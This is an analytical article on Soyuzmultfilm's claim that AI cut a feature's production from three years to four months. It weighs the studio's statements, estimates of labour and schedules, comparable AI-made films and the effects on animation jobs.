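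Faster models save time. AniMatrix originally needed 577 seconds per clip. Its developers trained a second version to get a similar result in 8 denoising steps instead of 40 and to run the network once per step instead of twice. Professional evaluators rated the fast version slightly higher for motion and stability and slightly lower for overall appearance. Automatic checks can also discard obvious failures. *Manga2Animate* (2026) describes a system that turns comics into animation and checks its own video clips. In the paper's comparisons, other systems added strangers to a scene or turned a basketball game into tennis. Software has a good chance of catching such mistakes, but a person still needs to check for subtler ones, such as a slightly wrong smile.

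The artist's skill matters too. Cao's colleagues found that Seedance 2.5 follows instructions more literally than its predecessor, which filled in vague descriptions. They got worse results when they couldn't describe the camera and lighting precisely, and eventually went back to the older model.

### One ten-second shot

A ten-second drawn shot might show a girl crossing a garden, kneeling and speaking to a stone, which begins to glow. The shot has 240 frames, but animators often show each drawing for two frames, so the girl needs 120 drawings. In the old process, a layout artist plans the shot, a painter makes the garden and an animator draws perhaps 12 keyframes. Assistants draw the other 108, colourists paint all 120, and a compositor adds the glow and combines the layers.

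The studio can use AI in two main ways. It can keep the animator's 12 keyframes and have a model such as ToonComposer generate the rest in several short pieces, or it can paint only the first frame and have an image-to-video model generate the entire shot. The figures below are rough estimates in person-days, including time to choose and correct the results.

| Job | By hand | From 12 key sketches | From one first frame |
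|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Background | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Keyframes or first frame | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| In-betweens | 6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Colouring | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Lip movement | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Compositing | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **18** | **8** | **4** |

Working from key sketches makes producing the shot slightly more than twice as fast, and drawing the keyframes becomes the largest job. Layout, keyframes and compositing would still take five days even if the model did its part perfectly and instantly, so this method could never be more than 3.6 times as fast. Starting from one frame makes producing the shot four and a half times as fast, but the director gives up much of the control over how the girl walks and kneels.

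A studio can save more if it reuses one background for ten shots, or if it generates a whole 30-second scene from a storyboard instead of planning each shot separately. The second option also leaves some of the camera angles and cuts to the model. By these estimates, cutting labour ninefold would leave two person-days for the shot, about what the layout and background alone take in either AI version.

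## Where does Soyuzmultfilm say it will and will not use AI?

Soyuzmultfilm's managers say that AI will do the studio's routine work and people will keep the creative part. But they have divided the work in different ways since 2025, and some of the jobs they now give to AI, such as suggesting what a character could look like, aren't routine in the ordinary sense.

### The first list of tasks

Slashcheva described this division of work between AI and artists in September 2025, more than a year before the studio announced its four-month project. At the New Media Workshop, she said the studio had set targets for its use of AI and was already testing tools, according to the Russian news site www1.ru (2025). The studio was using them to restore old cartoons, automate character animation, generate backgrounds, give pictures a particular style, speed up rendering and simplify voice work. Slashcheva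 called AI an assistant that would reduce technical work, while artists and directors would keep the creative work.

Rendering is clearly routine, because the artists have made their choices before the computer starts. Character animation is harder to classify because it includes both routine work, such as filling in frames between key poses, and acting decisions, such as how Elda walks up to the sleeping stones when everyone expects her to fail. "Voice work" is just as broad, since simplifying it could mean cleaning up a recording or replacing the actor with a synthetic voice.

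Managers who have to meet the targets for using AI also have a reason to look for new uses, and may start to count more of the work as routine.

### The April correction

Slashcheva made her remark about a hybrid of traditional techniques and AI on 8 April 2026, Russian Animation Day. She also chairs the board of AAKR, the country's Animation Film Association, and has used the holiday to speak about the state of the industry. In AAKR's *Yuliana Slashcheva*, she pointed to the rising cost of technology and labour, which would give any studio a reason to want AI in all its productions.

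By lunchtime on 9 April, Sukhorukov had reported the studio's correction in the business magazine *Profile*. The studio was probably concerned about the word "all", because readers could easily take "all production" to include writing and directing, an awkward message from a studio famous for hand-made films. But in Sukhorukov's account, "all production" is outside the quotation marks, and Slashcheva is quoted only as saying that it "will become a hybrid of traditional technologies and AI". She may have said "all" as well, but the quotation doesn't show that she did.

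Slashcheva's statement and the quick correction can both be true. She was describing how widely the studio would use AI, while the correction limited which tasks it would do. If a model draws the in-between frames in every film and people do everything else, all of the studio's production is hybrid and AI still does only routine work. That is close to what Slashcheva had said in September. The statements conflict only if she meant that AI would take part in every stage of a film, including the script and direction.

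The studio was also encouraging the public to use AI much more freely. With Sber, Russia's largest bank, and the programming school School 21, it was running a contest for families to make their own animated films with AI. Entries were open until 10 April, so the contest was still running when the studio promised to restrict its own AI use. AAKR's *Well, AI, Just You Wait!* takes its title from the contest, whose name is a play on *Nu, pogodi!* ("Well, just you wait!"). Running an amateur contest doesn't commit the studio to working the same way, but it shows that the studio had no general objection to AI-made cartoons.

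### What the studio was doing by August

At the Moscow International Film Week in late August 2026, general producer Yulia Osetinskaya gave the most detailed account of the studio's AI use. Lenta.ru reported that the studio used AI to make short videos with popular characters, including Cheburashka, because making them by hand was too slow and expensive. It also used AI for crowds and for prototypes of characters, costumes, places and props.

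The Cheburashka videos are finished works that viewers see. Osetinskaya justified using AI for them by the time and money it saved, which is a different test from whether the work is routine. Animating a short joke with a famous character can take a lot of skill and still cost more than the video is worth to the studio.

The prototypes go further beyond the April promise, because choosing a heroine's face and clothes is among the most creative work in a film. How far they go depends on what the artists do with the pictures. If a designer looks at fifty generated coats and then draws her own, AI has mainly replaced a search for reference pictures. If she picks one and corrects the buttons, the model has done much of the design. The makers of *Kaifsk: City of Gnomes*, a series that combines live action with generated images, described a more cautious method at the same event. According to Ilya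 Shutov, the series' creative producer, they generated the town of Kaifsk, but dozens of artists had worked on the sketches for it.

Osetinskaya also described an experiment in converting *Umka*, a children's series with 104 finished episodes, from 2D to 3D. Much of the work is routine because people have already written, designed and timed the episodes. But a drawing shows a character from only one side, so somebody has to decide what the other side looks like and where the shadows fall. She hoped that the studio could eventually use the same method to restore its classic cartoons and make them more modern. Making *Hedgehog in the Fog* look modern would go beyond restoration work such as removing scratches, because it would change Norstein's artistic choices.

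### People in charge

On 31 August, Mashkovtsev joined a discussion at Russia's Civic Chamber, a body that advises the government, about protecting human creativity as AI develops. Participants considered rules that would let AI advance without harming the creative industries, according to AAKR's *Animation Industry Representatives Discuss Protecting Human Creativity in the Age of AI* (2026).

Evgenia Rykalova, who became the studio's brand director in July, says AI can't fully replace the person who decides whether to launch a project, although it has already changed how companies work with content. She explained why in *«Это капитализация индустрии, а не кризис»* (Belova, 2026), an interview published on the trade site Sostav on 24 September. Rykalova's job includes finding stories that can grow into films, games and other products. She came from book publishing and considers a book the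 cheapest way to test a story. By that standard, Ivanova's series had already been tested before the studio adapted it.

Leaving this decision to a person adds almost no production time, because the decision comes before production starts. The studio could therefore respect Rykalova's limit completely and still have AI generate every picture in the film.

After the October announcement, Mashkovtsev told NEWS.ru that AI could be used to make an original project but was useful only if a person directed it, according to RT's 27 October summary of the interview. He said that cinema and animation grew out of new technology, and that AI had come to replace earlier technologies.

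Comparing AI to earlier tools is a fair argument for using it, since the studio's first animators saved labour with celluloid and later ones with computers. But the comparison doesn't settle which decisions people should keep, because a video model, unlike celluloid, can suggest how a character should move.

Mashkovtsev's condition also differs from the April promise, which would keep AI out of design and acting by limiting it to routine tasks. He requires only human direction, so a studio could use AI for both as long as someone says what to make and chooses among the results. The difference may just be one of emphasis, because Mashkovtsev was talking about cinema in general, but his version would allow much faster production.

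Directing also takes time. Yana Shmailova and Ekaterina Kononenko, co-founders of the platform Forge Cinema AI, said at the August event that one usable minute of an action scene requires a thousand generated minutes, far more than *Hell Grind* needed. If assistants reject most of that video, they are also making some of the director's choices.

Mashkovtsev believes that viewers don't think about how a film was made and care more about its moral content. In June, Slashcheva similarly told Kashevarova that the studio's films were about kindness, respect and love. If a film's values are what make it a Soyuzmultfilm film, the studio can change its methods a great deal without feeling it has given up anything essential. An animator who thinks the drawing is part of what makes a film good would disagree.

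### Which tasks count as routine?

Together, these statements give AI a large part of the production.

| Work | Who does it, according to the studio | Is it routine? |
|---|---|---|
| Rendering | AI helps to speed it up | Yes |
| Crowds | AI generates them | Mostly |
| Backgrounds and visual style | AI generates or applies them | Only once an artist has set the style |
| Character animation | AI automates at least some of it | In-betweens are, acting isn't |
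| Characters, costumes, places and props | AI makes prototypes | No |
| Short videos with famous characters | AI makes them | Partly |
| Creative decisions | Artists and directors | No |
| Launching a project | A person, possibly with help from AI | No |

Neither Slashcheva's list nor Osetinskaya's includes scripts, storyboards, editing or music. These jobs presumably count as creative work, though Mashkovtsev's condition would also allow AI to help with them.

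### Can routine work alone explain the cut?

AI can't cut the production of a whole film from three years to four months. The schedule below divides a three-year critical path into stages of plausible length. In the strict version, AI does only the work that most animators would call routine. The broad version adds design and keyframes, and assumes the studio has taken the prototypes and automated character animation as far as they can go.

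| Stage | Months | Strict version | Broad version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | 6 | People | People |
| Storyboard | 6 | People | People |
| Design | 5 | People | AI |
| Models and backgrounds | 4 | AI | AI |
| Keyframes | 5 | People | AI |
| In-betweens and colour | 5 | AI | AI |
| Lighting and compositing | 3 | AI | AI |
| Final sound | 2 | People | People |
| **Months left to people** | | **24** | **14** |

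Even if the work given to AI took no time, the film would still take two years in the strict version and fourteen months in the broad one. Other films would divide the time differently, but moving a few months between stages wouldn't bring the strict version down to four months.

The result changes if the studio finished the script and storyboard before it started counting. Suppose the remaining stages fill the three years in the same proportions. The strict version still leaves 18 months of work to people. In the broad version, only three months of sound work remain at the old speed, so the studio would have one of its four months for the other 33 months of work. That is extremely fast, but the studio could make the schedule easier to meet by adding people or starting the sound earlier.

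The October announcement is easiest to reconcile with the April promise if the three years refer to a single routine job, such as drawing the in-betweens and colouring for a 90-minute drawn film. If every ten seconds took as much work as the shot of the girl in the garden, doing this by hand would take 4,860 person-days, or about three years for a crew of six or seven. If animators still drew the key sketches and a model filled in the rest, it would take 810 person-days, which ten people could complete in four months. The animators would keep control of the acting.

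One weakness of this reading is that six or seven people is a small crew for the largest job in a feature film. A studio with many productions under way would normally assign more people before accepting a three-year wait. The calculation also assumes a drawn film. In a 3D film, the computer already fills most of the gaps between poses, so there would be much less of this work for AI to save.

The statements conflict if the three years cover the production from design to finished picture. AI would then have had to speed up the designs and the characters' acting as well as the routine work, which is more than the studio promised in April. That use of AI would still fit Slashcheva's hybrid and Mashkovtsev's requirement that a person direct the AI.

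The second reading is somewhat more likely, because a single routine job rarely takes three years and the studio was already using AI for design in August. If the four months ended shortly before the October announcement, Osetinskaya was speaking in the middle of that period. But she was describing the studio's work in general, and the Ivanova film may have followed stricter rules. The studio could also argue that prototypes are routine work because an artist finishes them. However, if AI can propose the heroine's face and animate her without breaking the April promise, the promise protects little beyond the script, the storyboard and the right to reject what the model makes.

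## How does the four-month figure compare with other animation made with AI?

Four months is very short even for a production that relies on AI. Of three Chinese AI features from 2026, one took a year and the other two took more than a year and a half. *Critterz*, the best-known Western project, has already overrun its nine-month plan. *Where the Robots Grow*, a small British film from 2024, took only three months, but its makers released it free on YouTube. AI reduced crew size much more than production time in the projects that have figures for both.

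### *Critterz*

In September 2025, the producers of the animated family film *Critterz* planned to make it in nine months for less than $30 million. A major animated feature typically takes three years and costs $100–200 million, according to eNCA's *OpenAI backs AI-animated film for Cannes debut*. The producers hoped to show the film at Cannes in May 2026. OpenAI supported the project with its tools, but the money came from Federation Studios, the parent company of one of the producers, SpaceDaily reported.

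The nine months did not include the earliest work. Chad Nelson, one of the producers, had made the first concept art with OpenAI's image model DALL-E 2 three years before the announcement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI backs "Critterz" to show generative AI can deliver*. A five-minute film with the same characters followed in 2023. Its director, Nik Kleverov, said in Fast Company's *OpenAI killed the tool behind this AI film* that AI had created only the characters and their world, and that his team had animated the short with ordinary software. So the feature started from existing designs, as the Ivanova film may have done with Petrovska's illustrations. For the feature, artists' drawings would guide the models, actors would record the voices, and OpenAI's video model Sora would generate sequences.

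OpenAI then announced Sora's closure in March 2026, shut the app and website on 26 April and planned to end developers' access on 24 September, according to The Next Web's *Sora shutdown leaves Critterz at the Cannes market without its model*. Kleverov could have kept using Sora for a few months, but he doubted it made sense to rely on a tool that would soon lose support. His team started to rebuild the film with other models and took only parts of it to the Cannes film market. The producers were still looking for a new AI partner and a distributor, and planned to release the film in the first quarter of 2027, according to Bloomberg's *AI Film ‘Critterz’ Looks for Tech Partner After OpenAI* (2026).

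A release in that quarter would come 16 to 18 months after the announcement. Distribution takes some of that time, but if work continues until shortly before the release, the film will have taken about half the usual three years instead of a quarter.

At Cannes, co-producer James Richardson still spoke of nine months. Landymore reports in *OpenAI’s Attempt at an AI-Generated Pixar-Style Movie Is in Shambles* that Richardson said such a film would once have taken perhaps 300 people three years, or 200 people four years, and that his team was making it with 15. If everyone worked the whole time, the labour would fall eightyfold, from 10,800 person-months to 135, while the schedule would shrink only fourfold. SpaceDaily put the number of contributors at about 30, which would still mean a fortyfold cut in labour. These are a producer's estimates for an unfinished film, but they show that the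 team expected to save mainly by using hundreds fewer people, and less by finishing sooner.

Generating the clips probably won't hold up *Critterz*. Kleverov sometimes had to generate a shot 1,000 times to get one good enough to finish with visual effects. By July 2026 he needed about five to ten attempts, depending on how strong the keyframe was. At ten attempts per shot, a 90-minute film of 1,080 shots would need about 11,000 clips, compared with 68,000 at *Hell Grind*'s rate.

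### *Where the Robots Grow* and other small productions

Tom Paton directed *Where the Robots Grow*, a film about a farming robot who finds a human baby on a distant world. It runs for 88 minutes and came out on 17 October 2024, according to Plex's *Where the Robots Grow*. Nine people made it in under 90 days, according to a podcast interview with Paton, also titled *Where the Robots Grow*. ElevenLabs, whose voice and sound-effects models the studio used, gives the same figures, but it was advertising its products and probably got the numbers from Paton.

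According to Movieguide's *Would You Watch a Movie Made With AI?*, the studio also changed the order of the work. It planned the film's images with AI-assisted virtual production, moved the visual effects earlier and brought in the actors near the end, so most of the production didn't have to wait for them to be available. The staff worked only four days a week. Nine people working about 51 days each makes roughly 460 person-days, or slightly more than five for each minute of film. That is less than a quarter of the 24 person-days a minute estimated for generating a drawn shot from one frame, even though it also covers all the other work on the film. The subject probably helped, because a robot's hard body is easier to keep consistent than a girl's face and coat.

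*Where the Robots Grow* was released free on YouTube (Haldon, 2024, *'Where the Robots Grow' Video Review*), so it has no box office to judge it by. SpaceDaily described the reactions to it and to other early AI features, including the $405 *DreadClub: Vampire's Verdict*, as mixed. Still, *Where the Robots Grow* shows that a small team could finish a feature in three months with the tools of 2024. Soyuzmultfilm's four months could therefore cover a whole film if the studio accepted a similar standard, but that seems unlikely because its reputation rests on the quality of its pictures.

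Li Qingtong of Volcano Engine, the ByteDance cloud business that sells AI tools, described an even shorter schedule in the Economic Information Daily's *AI提效IP破圈 动画电影产业全链路升级* (2026). He said 15 people had made a 95-minute science fiction film in 14 days for about $500,000, and that it would once have cost about $50 million. If the film had 1,140 five-second shots, the crew completed about 81 a day. At the half-hour of review per shot in the *Toy Story* example, one director would have needed about 40 hours to review each day's shots, so the team must have accepted most shots quickly or shared the decisions. Li didn't name the film, so readers can't compare its pictures with those of a conventional feature.

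Films made by small crews have now reached cinemas too. About 31 people made *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, a dystopian film that opened in Los Angeles on 4 December 2026, according to Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026). CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (2026) reported that the film's director, Zack London, created every image with generative AI. The film consists of separate short stories, which avoids some of the difficulty of keeping one heroine consistent for 90 minutes. An adaptation of the Charovodye books could not avoid that difficulty in the same way, because Elda is in most of the story.

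### Three Chinese features

*The Reunion Journey* is a children's film about two panda siblings, with a cinema release set for 28 February 2026. AI shortened its production to one year, from the three to five that a conventional animated film takes, according to CCTV's *China's first fully AI-generated feature length animation set for release* (2026). Both figures come from the film's producer, because the state broadcaster CCTV belongs to China Media Group, which made the film with its own AI model. The saving is two years against the bottom of the usual range and four against the top. If both projects are measured against Soyuzmultfilm's three-year baseline, the Chinese producer saved 24 months and the Russian studio 32.

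*Sanxingdui: Future Past* took much longer than four months, although AI generated all of its images. The 100-minute science fiction film follows an astronaut who travels back to the ancient Shu civilisation of Sichuan. According to Shi (2026), in *首部拿“龙标”的AI电影票房破50万，100分钟留得住观众吗？*, the Chinese company Bona Film Group started developing it in the second half of 2024, after making a short AI series on the same subject, and nearly a hundred people took part. It opened on 23 October 2026, about two years after development began.

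Bona had a version it could have shown six months earlier. Caixin's *Bona Film Wins Approval for China’s First AI Movie in Theaters* (2026) reported that the authorities approved the film for cinemas in April. But the video models kept improving, and the crew kept regenerating shots until the last days before the release. It replaced about half the shots in the trailers from March and May, according to the Economic Observer's *成本千万替掉三亿实拍，国内首部AI电影来了* (2026). The crew generated more than 1.2 million still images, about a thousand for every five seconds of film. Qu Jixiaojiang, a producer, said AI had greatly reduced the cost but trial and error took longer.

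Some of the delays came from the early models. The script had a woman walk up to a boy and hug him, but the picture became garbled as soon as their arms overlapped. After many failed attempts, the writers had the woman stop and look at the boy instead, and the crew changed the storyboard and generated the scene again. Writing, image generation and editing all ran at the same time, which should shorten a schedule, but it also meant that a problem in editing could send everyone back to the script.

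The film's savings are hard to measure. Lang (2026), in *China’s First AI Feature Earns Just $253,000 In 11 Days*, gives a reported cost of $1.5 million. If a hundred people had worked on it full time for two years, that would have paid each about $625 a month and left nothing for computing. Most must have worked on it only part of the time, or the figure leaves out some costs. According to DoNews' *首部AI院线电影票房遇冷，但字节、快手仍在冲击大银幕*, Jiang Defu, Bona's chief executive, said a live-action version would have cost at least 300 million yuan, while Qu put it at 800–900 million. Both were in charge of the film, yet their estimates differ by a factor of almost three, so the baseline for calculating savings is little more than a guess.

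The film is also a poor guide to animation because its baseline is live action, and an animated film has no shoot for AI to remove. An industry insider told Zhang (2026), in *从概念演示到搬上大银幕，AI电影迎来院线大考*, that AI had only removed the shoot, leaving the script, storyboard, editing, sound and colour work. In its first eleven days, *Sanxingdui* earned about a sixth of its reported cost. TMTPost's *首部AI电影进院线* (2026) judged it not good enough to make people forget the ticket price, but not so bad that it wasn't worth watching.

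The third film, *疍家风云* (roughly "Stormy Times of the Tanka", after the boat-dwelling people of southern China), has the most useful schedule for comparison. More than a hundred people worked for 19 months on the animated feature, which runs about 100 minutes and went online on 5 December 2026. They drew the storyboards by hand, planned scenes in 3D and used AI mainly for animation and rendering, according to The Beijing News's *AI长片做出来了，还需算清成本账* (2026). The script took about six months, leaving about 13 months for everything else. The artwork and the video generation each took 13 to 14 months and overlapped, because the artists often had to go back and correct the picture used to make a bad clip.

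The Chinese crew's script alone therefore took longer than Soyuzmultfilm's four months. If Soyuzmultfilm already had a script, its four months should be compared with the 13 months the Chinese crew needed for pictures and video, which would make Soyuzmultfilm more than three times as fast.

A model makes a clip in about a minute, but generating the video took 13 months because the crew had to choose and repair clips. For one fight on a boat, an action director first staged the scene in a studio with the deck marked out at full size. The team then redesigned it in 3D, generated a large number of clips and kept the moments in which the fighters' positions and movements matched. Sometimes these didn't fit together, and the team had to add shots to the storyboard and start again. The general director, Li Wei, found the process more tiring than making a traditional film.

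Co-director Cao Han thought that a film this realistic might have taken more than a thousand people several years by conventional methods. His colleague Zhang Yumeng was more cautious, pointing out that the team had never made a similar film that way and so had nothing to measure the saving against. Soyuzmultfilm is better able to measure its saving, because it was making *Malusha* in the same summer and has decades of records from other films.

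All three long productions for which details exist (*Critterz*, *Sanxingdui* and *疍家风云*) changed AI models during production, either because the old one became unavailable or because a better one came out. Each change means testing the new model and remaking old shots. A four-month production largely avoids this work because the crew can choose a model at the start and keep it to the end.

### Russian studios

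Speed has also become a selling point in Russia. Pavel Gutkovsky, who runs production at the animation company YARKO, said in August 2026 that a feature used to take four or five years and that the industry was gradually reducing this to about three. Ivan Lyashchenko, who visited the company for the technology magazine Computerra, describes the use of neural networks in production and game engines instead of conventional rendering in *Как технологии меняют производство российской анимации* (2026). He also writes that studios can no longer speed up just by hiring more people, because organising complicated productions takes so much time. YARKO works on the creative, technical and business questions together from the start.

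Going from four or five years to three cuts production time by 25 to 40 per cent, far less than Soyuzmultfilm's 89 per cent. But Gutkovsky's figure also makes the studio's three-year baseline more believable, because it suggests that Russian features made with modern tools were coming down to three years in 2026. Soyuzmultfilm therefore probably didn't exaggerate its saving by choosing an outdated schedule. However, studios may already have made the easier savings to reach three years, which makes a further ninefold cut more surprising.

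Vadim Sotskov, the head of KinoAtis, the studio behind the *Belka and Strelka* films, told ProfiCinema in August 2026 that creativity and speed were the two factors that would decide the future of animation. This helps explain why a studio would want to announce a short schedule, but his opinion about the market can't show how much faster anyone has become.

The clearest saving on a single task in Russia comes from the clay-animated film about the Nizhny Novgorod militia. RT reports that AI helped make its crowd of more than 200 figures, which would have taken years by hand. If AI cut this to a few weeks, the saving was larger than Soyuzmultfilm's on its whole project.

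The time saved depends on the size of the studio. The crowd would take one sculptor 600 working days but ten sculptors only 60, so the method can save a small studio years and a large one only three months. The method also has a limit, though a film with 200 extras may never reach it. Li Tian'ang, who is directing Bona's second AI feature, told the Economic Observer that models could reliably generate a formation of a hundred people, but that with a thousand, the faces at the edges became distorted on a cinema screen unless the crew combined several pictures.

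### Which comparisons are fair?

*The Reunion Journey* and *疍家风云* are the closest matches. *The Reunion Journey*, the panda film, is a family animation from a state-owned producer with a similar baseline, and its one-year schedule covers the whole production. *疍家风云* aims at realism, which needs more repair than a stylised cartoon, but it is the only one of these films whose schedule lists writing separately from making the pictures. Both films took at least three times as long as Soyuzmultfilm's project.

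*Critterz* has the right audience and the same three-year baseline, so it will be a good comparison once it is finished, but its nine-month schedule is only a plan for now. *The Furry Wild West*, a family feature that the AI studio Arcana Labs announced in August 2026, may become an even better comparison because its makers plan to use AI only for the animation, according to *AI Studio Arcana Labs to Produce Family Animated Feature* (Cheng, 2026). Soyuzmultfilm promised a similar approach in April.

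*Where the Robots Grow* is similar in length and production time, but a team of nine releasing a film on YouTube can accept images that a famous studio would reject. *Sanxingdui* imitates live action, and the production schedule of *Gods Don't Give Gifts* is unknown. YARKO's figures help check the three-year baseline, and the Nizhny Novgorod film helps in judging how much AI can save on one job.

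### Do the large savings come from whole films or single tasks?

For whole films made to a cinema standard, AI has shortened schedules by a factor of about two to five. *The Reunion Journey* is at the top of this range if its baseline was five years. *疍家风云* is near the bottom if "several years" means three, and *Critterz* will be too if it comes out on time in 2027. Savings of ninefold or more in calendar time are much easier to find in single tasks, such as modelling a crowd. *Where the Robots Grow* is a doubtful exception. It took three months, a twelfth of three years, but a team of nine would have been unlikely to attempt a conventional feature in three years.

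The labour savings are larger than the time savings. If *疍家风云* would have needed a thousand people for three years, it would have taken 36,000 person-months. A hundred people working for all 19 months put in 1,900 person-months, about a nineteenth of that, while the schedule was only halved. The producers used most of the saving to work with a smaller crew. A studio that already employs many artists could instead keep a large crew and finish sooner. To do 1,900 person-months of work in four months, it would need 475 people, which is too many for most studios. But a simpler visual style, existing designs and better models could reduce that number a lot.

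Wang Changtian, chairman of Beijing Enlight Media, the main producer of the hit *Ne Zha 2*, doubts that AI can fix the fundamental bottlenecks of China's animation industry, according to Caixin's *Studio Chief Behind Megahit ‘Ne Zha 2’ Lays Out AI’s Limits* (2026). The schedule of *疍家风云* supports him in one respect, because the film still needed six months of writing and a long series of corrections even though AI did much of the animation. If Soyuzmultfilm's four months covered everything from script to final sound, the studio would have been far faster than every comparable cinema production. The figure would be much more consistent with the other films if it covered only a single long stage, or production from finished designs.

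### The projects side by side

A dash in the table means there is no reliable figure. The times for *Sanxingdui* and *Critterz* are measured up to release, so production may have been somewhat shorter.

| Project | Length | Team | Budget | Usual time | Time with AI | What AI did | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soyuzmultfilm's Ivanova adaptation | – | – | – | 3 years | 4 months | Not specified | Still to come |
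| *Critterz* | Feature | 15 to 30 | Under $30 million | 3 years | 9 months planned, at least 16 likely | Images and movement, from artists' drawings | Missed Cannes, planned for early 2027 |
| *Where the Robots Grow* | 88 min | 9 | – | – | Under 3 months | Virtual production, voice and sound tools | Free on YouTube, mixed reactions |
| *The Reunion Journey* | Feature | – | – | 3 to 5 years | 1 year | The whole animation | Cinemas, set for February 2026 |
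| *Sanxingdui: Future Past* | 100 min | Nearly 100 | About $1.5 million | – | About 2 years | All images, some sound | $253,000 in 11 days |
| *疍家风云* | About 100 min | Over 100 | – | Several years | 19 months | Mainly animation and rendering | Online, December 2026 |
| *Gods Don't Give Gifts* | Feature | About 31 | – | – | – | All images | Los Angeles, December 2026 |
| Russian features, according to YARKO | Feature | – | – | 4 to 5 years | About 3 years | One of several new tools | – |
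| Nizhny Novgorod clay film | Short | – | – | Years, with a handmade crowd | – | Over 200 crowd characters | – |

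## What does faster production do to animators' work and to audiences?

Faster production eliminates animators' jobs unless studios make more films or put more work into each one. Soyuzmultfilm's reduction from three years to four months is in calendar time, so the labour in its project may have fallen by more or less than that. If labour also fell to a ninth, the studio would need nine times as many such projects to employ the same number of animators, unless it put more work into each one.

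### A team of 90

A team of 90 working for three years puts 3,240 person-months into a film. At a ninth of the labour, the same film takes 360. The studio can keep all 90 people and finish in four months, or keep ten of them and finish in three years. Either way, one film every three years now provides steady work for only ten people. The number of jobs is therefore

jobs = 10 × *n* × *r*

where *n* is the number of films the studio makes in three years, and *r* is the labour it puts into each one, as a multiple of 360 person-months. All 90 jobs survive only if *n* × *r* is at least 9.

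| Films in three years | Labour per film | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360 person-months | 10 |
| 3 | 360 person-months | 30 |
| 3 | 1,080 person-months | 90 |
| 9 | 360 person-months | 90 |

The third row is the most attractive for animators, because the studio makes three times as many films and still spends three times the minimum on each. Large studios similarly used faster computers to make more detailed pictures. But a studio under pressure to save money can choose the first row.

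State funding limits how many films a Russian studio can make. Cheaper production lets the Cinema Fund pay for more films, but costs fall by less than labour does because actors, musicians and advertising don't get cheaper. If a fifth of the budget goes on such expenses and the rest falls to a ninth of its previous level, a film costs 29% of what it did before. The same money then pays for about three and a half films, which would employ 35 of the 90 people.

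Cinemas have limited room too. If the thirteen animated features that applied to the Fund in July became 117, cinemas would have to open more than two a week for a year, even though family films do best in the school holidays. A family that now sees three animated films a year would have to see 27 to keep pace. Online series and short videos have more room to grow, but they compete with everything children want to rewatch.

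Even if a studio keeps the same number of jobs, the mix will change. In the ten-second shot of the girl in the garden, drawing in-betweens and colouring by hand took half of the labour, so this work would employ 45 people in a team of 90. Keyframes would employ 15. When a model works from the animator's key sketches, the shot takes 8 person-days instead of 18, and the studio can keep all 90 people by making two and a quarter times as much film. It then needs about 34 people for keyframes but only 17 for in-betweens and colouring, a loss of 28 junior jobs.

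### What has happened to jobs so far?

In January 2024, CVL Economics published a survey commissioned by the Animation Guild, the union of Hollywood's animation workers, and other artists' groups. It pointed to a wave of merged, replaced and eliminated jobs, according to Animation Magazine's *Animation Guild Co-Commissioned Study on AI Jobs Impact “Demands Urgent Attention”* (2024). The survey of 300 entertainment executives forecast that generative AI would significantly affect about 21.4% of American film, television and animation jobs by 2026, according to *Gen AI & the prospect for Animation Jobs* (2025). In a 2024 HarrisX survey reported by Cartoon Brew, 55% of entertainment workers expected AI to have a major impact on animators within two years.

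Employment in American film and video production fell 17%, from 223,800 people in May 2024 to 185,200 in February 2026, according to preliminary figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In Los Angeles County, production jobs fell by more than 35% between October 2022 and February 2026, according to Duke University. These figures cover all film production, and animators may have done better or worse than camera crews.

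Axios (2026) reported in September that film and sound recording accounted for about a third of the 370,000 jobs the American information sector had lost since 2022. AI is probably not the main reason for those film and sound recording losses. Axios blamed the end of the streaming boom, mergers and the move of production abroad, though it said AI was starting to affect hiring. Animators had complained about low wages, burnout and outsourcing before their 2024 contract talks, according to TheWrap's *Animation Anger*.

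The most detailed study, Otis College's *Creative Disruption* (2026), covers California, where film, television and sound jobs fell by 29.6% between late 2022 and 2025. On all three of the researchers' measures of exposure to AI, the most exposed quarter of creative jobs had grown faster than jobs in the wider economy, whereas those jobs should have suffered most if AI had caused the decline. The researchers attribute half of the state's creative job losses to conditions particular to California, such as high costs.

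This is good evidence that there was no mass replacement of creative workers by 2025, but it is weaker evidence about animators now. One of the three measures covers exposure to language models, which don't generate images, and another dates from 2021, before useful video models existed. The employment data also predate the tools studios were using in summer 2026.

The researchers also interviewed more than 20 people in animation, visual effects, editing and software. None of them said AI had replaced a whole role. But one video editor lost the budget for an assistant after hearing about "great tools" that could help, so a studio can cut a job without replacing everything the person did. Interviews with working professionals also leave out beginners who were never hired.

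The people who kept their jobs didn't necessarily have an easier time. A 3D animator complained of unrealistic expectations about speed, and some workers hid their use of AI because they feared looking expendable. The owner of a visual effects company said that on one television production, 15 artists were fixing the AI's output, and their pay cancelled out the savings. If that happened often, far fewer jobs would be lost than the ninefold fall in labour implies, and the studio would have saved little or nothing.

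Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) offers more hopeful evidence. American job postings for creative professionals rose over six months, and a survey of 1,433 creative workers suggested that AI was redistributing work, with little sign of replacement. But Adobe sells AI tools to these workers, and six months is a short period in an industry that hires film by film.

### What have the unions won?

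The Animation Guild's members wanted much more protection from AI than they got. In a March 2024 survey, 61% were extremely concerned about their job prospects, 87% wanted to stop studios from training models on their work, and 67% wanted protection if they refused to use AI, according to Kidscreen's *The Animation Guild sounds the alarm*.

The contract that followed runs from 2024 to 2027. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that it raises wages by 7%, 4% and 3.5%, about 15% in total, and requires studios to notify and consult the union about AI, but that three of the union's negotiators opposed it over its AI terms. Members cannot refuse to use generative AI, and studios may train models on drawings they buy from members, according to Perkins Coie's *Why Studios Training AI on Artist Work Has Risks*. Still, 76.1% of voters accepted the deal, Cartoon Brew reported. Steve Kaplan, the guild's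 business representative, promised to lobby for laws and for tax incentives for human-made work, according to TheWrap's *Animation Guild Ratifies New Contract With Studios and Streamers*.

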